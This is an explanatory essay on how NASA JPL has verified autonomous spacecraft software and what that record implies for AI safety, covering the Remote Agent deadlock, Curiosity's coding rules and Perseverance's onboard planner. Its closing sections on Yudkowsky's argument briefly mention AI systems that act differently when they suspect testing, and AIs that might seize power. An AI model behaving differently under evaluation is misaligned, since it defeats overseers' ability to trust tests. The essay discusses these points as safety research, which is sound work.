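# NASA JPL's record as a precedent for AI safety

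## What JPL does and how its autonomous software has been checked

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), in Southern California, builds and operates robotic spacecraft for NASA, including the two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, and the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance. JPL unofficially dates its founding to Halloween 1936, when graduate students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) tried and failed to launch a small rocket. The US Army funded the early work and transferred the laboratory to NASA in 1958. According to The Planetary Society's *JPL at 90* (2026), JPL is still not technically a NASA center, because the government pays for it but Caltech manages it under contract. The contract runs through September 2028, and NASA (2026) plans to open the next one to competing bidders.

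### Why spacecraft have to act alone

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometers away (*Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026), so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to get there. The delay is longest for Voyager 1, which on 18 November 2026 became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth. A command now takes 24 hours to arrive, and the reply takes another 24 (Greenwood, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*, 2026).

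The probe had a fault when it passed that mark. Gohd (2026), in *Voyager 1 team, unbowed by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day distance milestone*, reported that the team was dealing with a recent communication problem, and Aviation Week's *NASA Confirms, Celebrates Long Interstellar Journey Of Voyager 1* (2026) reported that NASA was trying to restore the flow of science data. Engineers who send Voyager 1 a correction wait two days to learn whether it helped. They cannot replace parts and can repair a spacecraft only by sending it commands, so they cannot fix a fault that stops it from receiving them.

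A spacecraft has to make its own decisions when its situation changes faster than people on Earth can respond. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020), a paper written mostly by JPL engineers, compares how quickly the situation changes with how long it takes for the spacecraft to report, people on Earth to analyze the report and plan, and new commands to reach the spacecraft. A probe coasting through empty space can wait for commands despite the delay, but a lander falling toward the surface of Mars cannot. The impactor in JPL's Deep Impact mission had to steer itself because it had to hit a comet about 7 kilometers wide at 10 kilometers per second, and nobody could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit from the ground in advance.

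The loop is often much slower than the speed of light would allow, because data rates are low and a planet's rotation can hide a lander from Earth. One proposed Mercury lander would work through a night with no ground contact for six weeks. Waiting for instructions can also delay a mission. When something goes wrong, a spacecraft normally enters safe mode, suspending its work and protecting itself until it hears from the ground. Amini and colleagues cite the asteroid mission Dawn, where four days of lost thrust pushed back the first planned orbit of Ceres by 26 days.

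### What it means to check software

*Assurance for Autonomy* (May 2023), by Martin Feather and Alessandro Pinto of JPL, takes its definitions from a NASA technology roadmap. Automation means following a pre-planned set of instructions, such as a timed list of commands. Autonomy is a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. Missions need autonomy where circumstances vary too much for anyone to plan every response beforehand. Automated and autonomous programs can both be part of the flight software, which runs on board.

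A mission that hands control to autonomous software needs grounds for trusting it. *Assurance of Resilient Autonomy* (Feather, Havelund and colleagues, 2022) describes this trust as confidence that the software will not harm the spacecraft and will support the mission's objectives. Engineers start from a specification, a precise statement of what the software must and must not do. They then check that the software meets the specification, which is called verification, and that it does what its users need, which is called validation and is necessary because the specification may have those needs wrong.

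In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022), Steve Chien, a JPL researcher who has worked on several of the systems below, sorts methods of checking autonomous software into three groups. Testing means running the software on chosen inputs, both inside and outside the range it was designed for. Informal methods are design reviews, code reviews, safety analyses and coding guidelines, which depend on the knowledge of the people doing them. Formal methods use analysis or search to prove that software has, or lacks, a particular property.

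An invented example shows the difference. A rover has two cameras and one recorder, with a switch that connects one camera to the recorder at a time. A driving task photographs the ground ahead, and a science task photographs the sky. Each task checks that the switch is free, turns it to its own camera, takes a picture, and then releases the switch. If the switch is busy, the task waits. The specification is a single line requiring the switch to point to a task's camera whenever that task takes a picture.

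The program can fail if both tasks check the switch before either one turns it, because both will find it free. The driving task turns it to the ground camera, the science task then turns it to the sky camera, and the rover steers by a picture of the sky. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when concurrent tasks happen to run in a particular order.

- **Testing** may well miss it. The gap between the check and the turn lasts microseconds, so one task nearly always finishes before the other begins, and ten thousand runs could pass without a wrong picture.
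- **Informal methods** catch it if a reviewer notices that the check and the turn are separate steps, or if a coding rule forbids that pattern.
- **Formal methods** can catch it every time. A model checker is a tool that explores every reachable state of a simplified model of the program. If each task takes one picture, the six steps can occur in 14 different orders, and 8 of them break the specification. The tool reports one of the 8. Once the programmers merge the check and the turn into a single indivisible step, only 2 orders remain and both are safe.

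Chien also counts static code analyzers as formal methods. These tools scan a program's text for known kinds of mistakes without running it. They take far less effort than model checking, but an off-the-shelf analyzer has no information about which camera should be connected.

The corrected program could still fail validation. If the science task holds the switch for a two-minute exposure while the rover is moving, every picture comes from the correct camera, as specified, but the rover cannot see where it is going during those two minutes.

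Now suppose that a neural network, trained on recordings of past drives, decides which camera gets the switch. The behavior of such a learned system comes from data, not from rules that someone wrote. Engineers can still enforce the one-line specification by putting ordinary code between the network and the switch, and they can check that code as before. The network's choices are harder to check. "Favor the ground camera when there is a hazard ahead" is not a precise specification until someone defines a hazard in terms of pixels, and engineers usually train a network because nobody could write that definition. A reviewer who opens the network finds numbers instead of rules, and tests cover only the scenes that somebody thought to include. *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy* (Lin and Logsdon, 2026), a student project with a mentor at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, likewise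 concludes that complete specifications and exhaustive tests are impractical for learned behavior in general, and that evidence about a model does not automatically extend to the whole system around it.

JPL has already used a learned system on Earth to plan a rover drive. For a drive by Perseverance in December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models used the same images and data as human planners to generate waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes planning with Claude on Earth, then checking the plan on a digital twin of the rover before sending it to Mars. The check covered one plan at a time, and a plan is much easier to verify than the model that produced it.

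### The software that has flown

Chien's survey covers six pieces of autonomy software, plus the Curiosity rover's general flight software, which he includes as an example of standard practice. A dash marks a system whose size he does not give.

| Software | Where it flew | Lines of code | Testing and informal methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Deep Space 1, about 48 hours in 1999 | – | Testbeds of varying fidelity; automatic checks of plans | Model checking of one component |
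| Autonomous Sciencecraft | Earth Observing-1, 2004–2017 | Over 100,000 | Tests at every level; safety review | Static analyzers; some automatically generated checks |
| WATCH/SPOTTER (image analysis) | Mars Exploration Rovers | – | Tests up to a full rover on Earth; code walkthroughs | Static analyzers |
| AEGIS (choice of science targets) | Three generations of Mars rovers | Just under 30,000 | Tests up to a full rover on Earth; reviews | Static analyzers |
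| Curiosity flight software | Curiosity | – | Extensive tests; coding rules with automated enforcement | Model checking of critical code; code generation; four static analyzers |
| IPEX (onboard image processing) | A small Earth satellite | – | Unit and system tests; safety reviews | Static analyzers |
| Mars 2020 onboard planner | Perseverance | About 56,000 | Scenarios from about a year of rover operations; reviews | Static analyzers |

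Chien found that testing and informal methods made up most of the effort in every case. The formal methods were static code analyzers, with a few exceptions, notably the model checking and code generation on Curiosity. Trust in this software has therefore usually been based on extensive testing and expert review, with mathematical proof in a few places where engineers judged it worth the effort.

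The sample is small and includes only systems already approved for flight. Chien notes that only a small fraction of space missions carry significant autonomy software. Amini and colleagues blame institutional barriers, and complain that even functions with a good flight record do not become standard equipment. Among their examples of autonomy's value is AEGIS, which hit the preferred kind of rock outcrop more than 93% of the time on Curiosity, compared with 24% for blind targeting.

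Even heavily tested software retains some faults. Chien collects published rates of defects remaining in released software. The space shuttle's avionics, which NASA checked unusually thoroughly, had 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code, leading software companies had 0.2, and a broader survey found 1.4. At those rates, a program of 56,000 lines would have roughly 6, 11 and 78 remaining defects. Autonomous software is harder to test because mission teams want it where conditions vary most. In *Autonomica*, a JPL research project, Elaasar, Havelund and colleagues (2024) respond by automating how tests are generated and how their results are interpreted.

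### The Mars 2020 onboard planner

The last system in the table had not yet been used on Mars when Chien wrote his survey. It has since become the normal way of operating Perseverance, and it is the best-documented recent case of JPL letting software make decisions.

Earlier rovers followed a master sequence, a fixed timetable for waking, driving and sleeping. Operators had to predict how long each activity would take, and they padded their predictions. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of Curiosity in which activities took 28% less time than allotted on average. The onboard planner instead receives a list of up to 100 activities with priorities, permitted time windows, dependencies and energy limits. It schedules them in order of priority, puts each into a slot that satisfies the constraints, and does not revise earlier placements. A companion program starts an activity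 early if the previous one finishes early, or delays it if, say, a motor is still too cold. Larger deviations trigger a new schedule.

This method can miss the best schedule, but it needs little computing time on a 133-megahertz processor that has other work to do. The engineers also kept the design easy to analyze. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), they derived a formula for the planner's running time and proved that the planner always finishes. Partly because of that analysis, they replaced a numerical search in the heating calculations with a table lookup. They also left out a feature that would have adjusted the planner's timing to its workload, because the benefit did not justify the extra code and checking.

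Most of the software testing took place in 2022, when Perseverance had been on Mars for over a year, so the team could rework plans from the rover's operations. Parjan and Gaines count 154 requirements, which the team verified through 32 groups of tests. In one test, engineers forced an activity to fail and confirmed that the activity depending on it dropped out of the schedule while two later ones could still run. The team found 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones involved heating. It resolved some anomalies by changing the software and others with a workaround, such as a new flight rule, which is a written limit on what operators may command. The team then ran trials on a near-identical rover on Earth and three short trials on Mars, and the planner entered regular use on 5 October 2023.

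The two accounts differ slightly on formal methods. In his survey, Chien lists only static analyzers for the planner, and in his later talk he adds tools that detect memory errors during tests. Parjan and Gaines write that Mars 2020 developers, including some of the planner's team, also used model checking. Their sentence is about the rover's flight software as a whole, so it does not establish that anyone model-checked the planner.

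By 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols, or Martian days. It had run 10,688 scheduling cycles and carried out 11,864 activities, and the rover had driven 17.4 kilometers. Chien reports very few anomalies and says the mission returned to the old method only around solar conjunction, when the Sun interrupts contact with Mars. He helped develop the planner, and he does not give a count of the anomalies. Even so, nearly two years of daily use on a flagship mission is strong evidence that this kind of checking can work for this kind of software. The planner's freedom is narrow, though, because people write the activities and the limits, and the software chooses only when each activity happens or whether to drop it.

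People who debate AI safety draw three different lessons from JPL's work. Some cite it, chiefly the Remote Agent and Curiosity, as proof that engineers can verify autonomous software before they depend on it. Others take the spacecraft JPL has lost as a warning that careful engineers with elaborate procedures still miss fatal mistakes. Still others argue that JPL's methods require someone to write down what the software should do, and therefore do not apply to systems that learn their behavior from data.

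## The view that autonomous software can be verified before use

People who hold that engineers can verify autonomous software before depending on it often point to the Remote Agent, the AI software that ran JPL's Deep Space 1 probe for about two days in May 1999. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that makers of artificial organs should prove properties of their software rather than rely on tests alone. They list Deep Space 1 as a precedent, along with the driverless trains of the Paris Métro and the shutdown software of a Canadian nuclear plant. They report that formal analysis before launch found five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed, and that faults of the same kind later suspended the probe's operations in flight.

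The paper's one sentence on the in-flight failure leaves out a good deal. One of the five faults was not a timing fault. The failure was a single deadlock in code that the analysis had never covered, and it stopped the experiment but left the spacecraft healthy.

The general case for verification is that people write the program and can set limits its commands must respect, even though nobody reads those commands in advance. Engineers can search the program for faults and check its output against the limits. They can also require programmers to write in a style that makes faults easier to find.

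### The Remote Agent

NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL built the Remote Agent together. Operators gave it goals instead of timed commands, and three programs turned those goals into action. For the flight, the goals amounted to an hour of navigation work each day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine, according to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000).

The planner chose and scheduled tasks to meet the goals. Engineers had given it a model of the spacecraft with constraints, such as the need to point the camera at an asteroid before photographing it. The planner started from an incomplete plan, added whatever the constraints required, such as a turn to aim the camera, and backtracked when it reached a dead end.

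The executive carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, ran many tasks at once, and monitored the conditions those tasks relied on.

The fault diagnoser, Livingstone, compared the commands with the sensor readings that followed. Using a model of how each part behaves when it works and when it fails, it looked for a combination of states that would explain the readings. In one simulated fault, a thruster valve stuck shut. Livingstone could narrow the fault only to a pair of valves, so it recommended a control mode that would work whichever one had stuck. If no repair was possible, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and requested a new plan.

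### The 1997 analysis

Two years before the flight, researchers at Ames checked part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker written by Gerard Holzmann. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the work. SPIN could not read Lisp, the executive's programming language, so the team turned about 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model by hand. The modeling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. Each run took between half a second and 20 seconds and explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

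The model covered how tasks reserve conditions on the spacecraft. One task may need the camera on while another needs it off, so each task first locks the condition it wants in a shared table. Because conditions can also break unexpectedly, a monitoring task compares the lock table with a record of what is currently true on board, then sleeps until either changes.

The team checked two properties:

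- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it stops, either by itself or because the monitor stops it.

Using SPIN, the team found five errors. One broke the first property because the monitor could interrupt a task while it was releasing a lock, and the task would end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against this, but not the release itself. Three errors broke the second property. The fifth made the program run some code twice, which wasted time but did no harm. The paper's abstract calls all five concurrency errors, but its body calls only the first four that.

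One of the three errors in the second group turned out to matter most. It is a race condition, and it unfolds like this:

1. The monitor compares the lock table with the record and finds no mismatch.
2. It reads a counter that goes up with every change. The counter has not moved since the last reading, so the monitor is due to go to sleep.
3. Before it does, a condition breaks. The counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out, but the signal has no effect because the monitor is still awake.
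4. The monitor goes to sleep without reading the counter again. The tasks that rely on the broken condition carry on without a warning.

The Ames team suggested putting both the read and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler cannot switch to another task.

According to Havelund and colleagues, the Remote Agent's programmers said the study had found errors they would probably not have located otherwise. All the errors the team found in its simplified model were real errors in the Lisp code. But because the team never proved that the model preserved every fault in the code, a clean result would not have shown that the code was free of errors.

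### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 am Pacific time on 17 May 1999. By about 7 the next morning, it had failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. Its executive had stopped making progress, although its other components and the spacecraft were healthy. Controllers used the executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run, with about 70% of the experiment's objectives met (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*).

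The fault had the same form as the one from 1997. Two tasks in the executive depended on signals from each other. One checked for a signal, found none, and went to sleep just after the signal arrived. The other then waited for a reply that the sleeping task could not send. In 1997, a later change could still have woken the monitor, but here each task was waiting for the other, so neither could resume.

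More than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed had not produced the deadlock. Testers do not control the order in which concurrent tasks run, and small differences in the operating environment can change that order. This supports the advocates because a model checker had already found this kind of fault, but testing missed it and it then happened in space.

The 1997 study did not prevent the failure on Deep Space 1, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended and nobody model-checked the new part. Havelund and colleagues say that they meant to evaluate the technique, and that they had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. Malhotra and colleagues concede that a proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, under stated assumptions, and only as far as any model matches the code. Deep Space 1 also shows that a proof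 about one part of a program does not cover parts added later.

Deep Space 1's own team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon. The Ames group then set out to find the fault over a weekend, without any contact with the people who already knew the answer. It received the source code on Friday. Some members read it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, which they passed to colleagues on Saturday without saying where they thought the fault was. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool the group had been developing since 1997, translated the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock.

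The diagnosis was quick, but it was not a blind test of the tool, because the group knew that a fault existed and that it involved an exchange of signals between two processes. Members on both sides also recognized the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search. The model checker confirmed a fault that human readers already suspected.

Meanwhile the Remote Agent team had written a patch and designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives, and had tested both together overnight in about ten hours. The mission's managers accepted the new run but refused to send the patch, because they thought it had had too little testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. During the run on Friday, a message about the ion engine was lost between the ordinary flight software and the Remote Agent, which left the Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The error was harmless,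 and the experiment met all its objectives. Bernard and colleagues wrote in 2000 that nobody had determined why the message was lost.

### Checking plans that nobody has seen

Model checking the executive gave no assurance about the planner, which could write a different plan for every situation. The planner had billions of possible inputs and outputs, and nobody would review a plan before it ran. Smith, Feather and Muscettola wrote in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (2000) that proving the planner's model met every requirement was almost certainly impossible in general. They tested a sample of plans instead.

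A program checked each plan by loading it into a database and treating every rule as a query, as Feather and Smith describe in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*. One rule, for example, required each idle period of the ion engine to begin exactly when one period of thrust ended and to end exactly when another began. The program automatically translated more than 200 of the planner's constraints into queries and took about two minutes per plan. The testers checked thousands of cases against hundreds of flight rules. This worked because, as Feather and Smith point out, checking one finished plan is much easier than planning, which requires searching through a huge number of possibilities.

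A plan can satisfy all the planner's constraints and still be wrong if the constraints are wrong. The testers therefore wrote a small, separate set of requirements in formal logic and asked spacecraft experts to review English translations of them. Smith and colleagues call this approach "not foolproof", because the requirements could be incomplete or the translations inaccurate.

Choosing the test cases was harder than checking the plans. The team varied 20 inputs, such as the start time and the length of turns, so that every pair of chosen values appeared together in some test. These tests missed a fault that depended on three quantities at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation session and the length of a turn. The team found it by luck during other work. The team also had to update the tests and diagnose failed plans by hand, which limited it to fewer than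 300 cases in each six-week cycle.

The planner showed no faults in flight, but it ran for only a few days, with goals close to those in the tests. Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of its reliability.

### What the approval to fly rested on

Researchers at Ames did the formal analysis of the executive as a feasibility study. The process that qualified the Remote Agent to fly relied on conventional testing and did not include this analysis. Havelund and colleagues add that the Remote Agent, as an experiment, did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software.

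Conventional testing was a far larger effort. Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports, most of them about bugs. They ran hundreds of tests on fast, crude simulators but only a few on the most realistic equipment, where ten tests could take four weeks. As the flight approached, even a good fix became risky because nobody had time to retest the whole system. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10. Often the team left a bug in place and tried to avoid the conditions that would trigger it.

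A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could also disable the Remote Agent completely. The managers trusted the software to run for a short time, after extensive testing and with this safeguard in place. Their decision is good evidence that a mission can use autonomous software responsibly, but weaker evidence that anyone had verified the software.

### Ten rules that a machine can check

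The pattern that the Ames team found in 1997 came back because nothing stopped programmers from writing it again. Coding rules can stop them if someone enforces the rules. In *The Power of 10* (2006), Holzmann, by then at JPL, complained that most sets of rules ran to well over 100 entries and had little effect on what programmers did. He proposed ten rules for safety-critical programs in C.

| Rule | Reason |
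|---|---|
| Use simple control flow, with no jumps and no function that calls itself | Tools can prove limits on memory use and running time |
| Give every loop a fixed upper limit that a tool can prove | The program cannot run away |
| Claim no new memory after start-up | Memory allocators behave unpredictably, and programmers misuse them |
| Keep each function to about 60 lines | A reader can check it as a unit |
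| Average at least two assertions per function | The program catches conditions that should never occur |
| Declare data in the smallest possible scope | Other code cannot corrupt it |
| Check every returned value and every input | Errors do not pass unnoticed |
| Limit the preprocessor, which rewrites code before compilation | Ten optional sections can mean 1,024 versions to test |
| Restrict pointers, which refer to data by its location | Tools can follow the flow of data |
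| Turn on all compiler warnings, run a static analyzer daily, and accept no warnings | Some warnings that look false turn out to be right |

Holzmann wanted rules specific enough for a tool to check, because nobody can reliably inspect hundreds of thousands of lines by hand. A limit on loops meets that standard, but "write clear code" does not. The rules also make other analysis possible. If no function calls itself and every loop has a limit, a tool can prove that a computation ends. The last rule is deliberately strict and requires programmers to rewrite even correct code if the analyzer can't interpret it correctly.

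None of this shows that a program does the right thing. A program could follow all ten rules and still steer a rover off a cliff. The rules also apply only to a program's text, so they do not constrain the numbers inside a neural network.

### How Curiosity's team used them

JPL applied this approach on a large scale to the Curiosity rover, which landed in August 2012. The mission used more code than all earlier Mars missions combined, and the software ran 120 tasks in parallel. JPL's standard for that code had 31 rules, several of them close to Holzmann's ten. JPL included a rule only if it addressed a kind of fault that had affected earlier missions and a tool could check it. The team also left its assertions on in flight, whereas earlier missions had disabled them after testing. If an assertion failed, the spacecraft would enter a safe state by default.

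Four static analyzers checked the code every night. The team used four because the analyzers' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A review tool called Scrub displayed the analyzers' reports beside comments from human reviewers, and the programmer responsible had to answer each one. In 145 reviews between 2008 and 2012, the team handled about 10,000 human comments and 30,000 tool reports. About 84% led to a change in the code, at nearly the same rate for human comments and tool reports. Programmers disagreed with 12.3% of the items, and the final review overruled them in a third of those cases.

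The team used SPIN on the parts where a timing fault would do the most damage, including the file system and the procedure that decides which of two computers takes control at start-up. The largest of these parts had about 45,000 lines, which engineers reduced by hand to a model of about 1,600. For smaller parts, a tool now extracted the model directly from the C code, cutting days of work to minutes. The team routinely reran the file system check after every change, and it often caught new mistakes. On Deep Space 1, by contrast, the burden of retesting had been a reason to reject late fixes.

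Despite all this checking, the team also wrote a second, simpler version of the landing software. It ran on the backup computer, ready to take over if the main one failed, but never had to.

Curiosity is better evidence than the Remote Agent in one respect, because the code checked was the flight software of a flagship mission. But most of that software carried out instructions rather than choosing its own actions. Curiosity shows that a team can check millions of lines of code for known kinds of mistakes, and a few critical parts for timing faults, but those checks do not test whether an autonomous system makes good choices.

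### Code written by AI

An automatic checker works the same way whoever wrote the program, so engineers can hold AI-written code to the same rules as human-written code. The available studies use MISRA, a set of rules from the car industry that is related to JPL's but longer. JPL's standard adds the MISRA rules for C only at its two highest levels, which cover safety-critical software and software for vehicles that carry people.

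*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models on the C++ version of MISRA. None produced fully compliant code, and the number of violations ranged from 13 to 67. However, each model corrected specific violations when someone pointed them out.

In a student report, *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Öztop (2026) tried six AI tools on the C version in December 2025. Each tool wrote two programs three times, with instructions to comply fully. On a simple checksum, the tools averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations per program. On a harder task, encoding data so that it contains no zero bytes, they averaged between 1 and about 15.

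Just over half of the violations on the harder task were of one advisory rule, that a function should have a single exit. Holzmann's rules explicitly do not require this, and he thought an early exit after an error was sometimes simpler. The raw counts therefore make the code look worse than it would under his rules.

Compliance was also a poor guide to whether the code worked. Claude had the fewest violations on the harder task, but only one of its three programs passed the functional test. All three of ChatGPT's passed, with about five violations each. Three attempts per tool are too few to show much about which model is better, and newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies. The results are also for first drafts, which JPL's process would not allow on a spacecraft, whoever wrote them. Since models can correct a violation once someone points it out, a model that works with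 an analyzer could probably remove most violations before a person reads the code. Claude's two failed programs had a different problem, extra zeros in the output, which only the functional test found.

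## The view that lost spacecraft are a warning for AI

Every method of checking misses some faults, and on a spacecraft one missed fault can end the mission. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, bases a warning about AI on this in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He argues that people will get only one real attempt at making it safe, because an ASI that turned on them could kill everyone before anyone could try again.

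### The argument from two Mars missions

Engineers designed Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive commands, including any to undo the mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that a repair channel does not make a distant machine as fixable as one engineers can walk up to, because they cannot use the channel to repair a fault in the channel itself.

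The other spacecraft Yudkowsky cites is Mars Observer, which stopped transmitting in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. In his account, fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded. The engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry, had earlier probes to learn from, and could test hardware in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Mars Observer had presumably survived smaller faults, but Yudkowsky points out that a project can recover from many errors and still have only one chance overall.

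He argues that AI developers face a harder version of both problems. They can experiment safely only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then apply what they learned to systems strong enough to do so. A strong system may also realize that it could defeat humanity. He compares relying on tests of weak systems to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

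Yudkowsky also doesn't think AI companies could solve the problem by copying NASA. A space mission starts from a design that should work for well-understood reasons, and NASA's process exists to deal with the surprises. If someone asked an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that makes people immortal, the engineer would refuse, because nobody knows what a working one would look like. Yudkowsky thinks scientists understand aging much better than they understand what happens inside a large language model, and that honestly applying NASA's process to ASI would mostly mean stopping development.

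### What happened to the two spacecraft

The main facts of both accounts are right, but each needs a correction. By November 1982 Viking 1 was communicating directly with Earth, because the last Viking orbiter had shut down in 1980, whereas Yudkowsky writes that the antenna lost its aim at the orbiter. This error does not affect his argument. NASA's Langley Research Center had managed the Viking project, and Martin Marietta had built the landers. JPL had built the orbiters and by 1982 was running what remained of the mission. The lander had by then lasted more than six years, though it was planned to last only 90 days.

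JPL managed Mars Observer, and General Electric's space division built it. NASA's investigation board, led by Timothy Coffey of the Naval Research Laboratory, considered a reaction between leaked oxidizer and fuel the most probable cause of the spacecraft's loss. The board believed the reaction ruptured the tubing while the fuel tanks were being pressurized, before the engine was due to fire. Controllers had turned off the transmitter for that step, so the board had no data to confirm its conclusion.

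The board also criticized the project for relying on designs and parts inherited from satellites in Earth orbit. This supports Yudkowsky's point that conditions in flight differ from the ones in which engineers gained their experience. It also makes the loss look more avoidable than he suggests, since the project used equipment that nobody had qualified for those conditions.

A commenter on the essay made a similar objection about Viking, that someone on Earth introduced the fatal error and more care before sending the update could have prevented it. Another commenter noted that the team was under some time pressure, because the battery would not have survived a complete discharge. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that nobody could correct the error afterward, not that it was unavoidable. But the objection matters for the remedy, because before an update is sent, a machine can check whether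 it overwrites memory that another program needs.

### How much can people learn beforehand?

Two well-known replies to Yudkowsky predate the essay. Both concern alignment, which means making an AI's goals match its developers' intentions. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accused him of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments. Christiano expects to learn a lot from experiments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise wrote, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, that people still learn from failures that do not kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that tries to seize power.

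Yudkowsky denies having claimed that nothing can be learned from earlier experiments. He writes that Mars Observer might have failed even sooner without earlier probes. What NASA had learned was useful but not sufficient. All three therefore accept that people can learn something from weaker systems, but they disagree about how much, and about how far it applies to stronger ones.

Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky came up in the comments, thinks that work with weaker AIs can substantially change the chance of catastrophe, depending on how much time developers have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He found nothing in the essay to change his estimate. That criticism is fair. Yudkowsky gives reasons for his claim that the step to ASI will be far bigger than the step from a test chamber to space, but no one can infer from two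 lost spacecraft how much knowledge will transfer between AI systems.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended Yudkowsky's conclusion with a more precise account, in which an attempt can be more or less of a "first". The first rocket to reach orbit is near one extreme, and a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is near the other. AI also raises a difficulty that rocket engineers never face, because an AI might try to work out whether it is being tested, and might behave differently when it thinks the stakes are real.

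Kokotajlo expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. His rough guess is that each has a one-in-three chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that two both succeed is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so at least one failure is more likely than not. He also says the odds can be improved with realistic tests, which make a later attempt less unfamiliar, and with monitoring and backup systems, which make a failure less likely to be fatal.

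Small satellites offer some evidence that engineers learn a great deal from repeating almost the same thing. According to another commenter, a former aerospace engineer, about half of the miniature satellites called cubesats launched through 2009 never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, which the commenter credits mostly to companies that flew many copies of one design and to teams that bought parts with a flight record. AI developers also get plenty of repetition, but they change their systems between one model and the next.

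Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compared ASI to space probes in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but some critics reject the comparison with engineering altogether. *IABIED Book Review* describes an objection that neural networks tolerate faults much better than rockets do. Engineers can often swap neighboring layers of a network with little loss of performance, and larger networks tend to be more robust, while a rocket with two parts swapped fails at once. This is a good reason not to expect AI to break down the way a rocket does, but it is weaker evidence about alignment, because a system that keeps working despite damage could also keep pursuing the wrong goal.

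### Can a mathematical guarantee apply?

Yudkowsky writes that statistics cannot provide solid guarantees for space probes, because test conditions never quite match flight conditions. He adds that aerospace engineers know this and that "none of them have ever even tried to suggest" that a mathematical guarantee could apply.

Nothing in JPL's record contradicts him if he means the outcome of a mission, but the remark is wrong if taken literally. The SPIN analysis of the Remote Agent checked every reachable state of a model, and the developers of Perseverance's onboard planner proved that it always finishes. These results do not depend on how often each situation occurs, so a change of conditions does not undermine them the way it undermines statistics.

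Model checking can guarantee properties of a model of the code, but not a mission's outcome. A proof about Mars Observer's software would not have covered the spacecraft's valves. One commenter on the essay proposed working within these limits by having developers of ASI formally verify a critical core of the code and test the proof's assumptions by experiment, much as cryptographers do.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

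NASA lost two more Mars missions in late 1999, and the investigators left a much fuller record of what went wrong. JPL managed both missions and navigated the spacecraft. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated them day to day.

Mars Climate Orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it faced. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar panel and made the wheels build up momentum, so the spacecraft regularly fired its thrusters to slow them. Each firing also nudged it off course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, and passed it to the navigators in a file. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the written specification required newton-seconds, but the program supplied pound-seconds.

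One pound of force is 4.45 newtons. Suppose a firing delivered 44.5 newton-seconds. The file listed it as 10, in pound-seconds, but the navigators read it as 10 newton-seconds. For a spacecraft of 629 kilograms, the real change in speed was 44.5 ÷ 629, or about 7 centimeters per second, but the navigators allowed for only 1.6. They were leaving out 78% of each firing's effect, and because the firings came 10 to 14 times more often than they had expected, the small errors added up over nine months.

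| Estimate | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September 1999 | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Estimate after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

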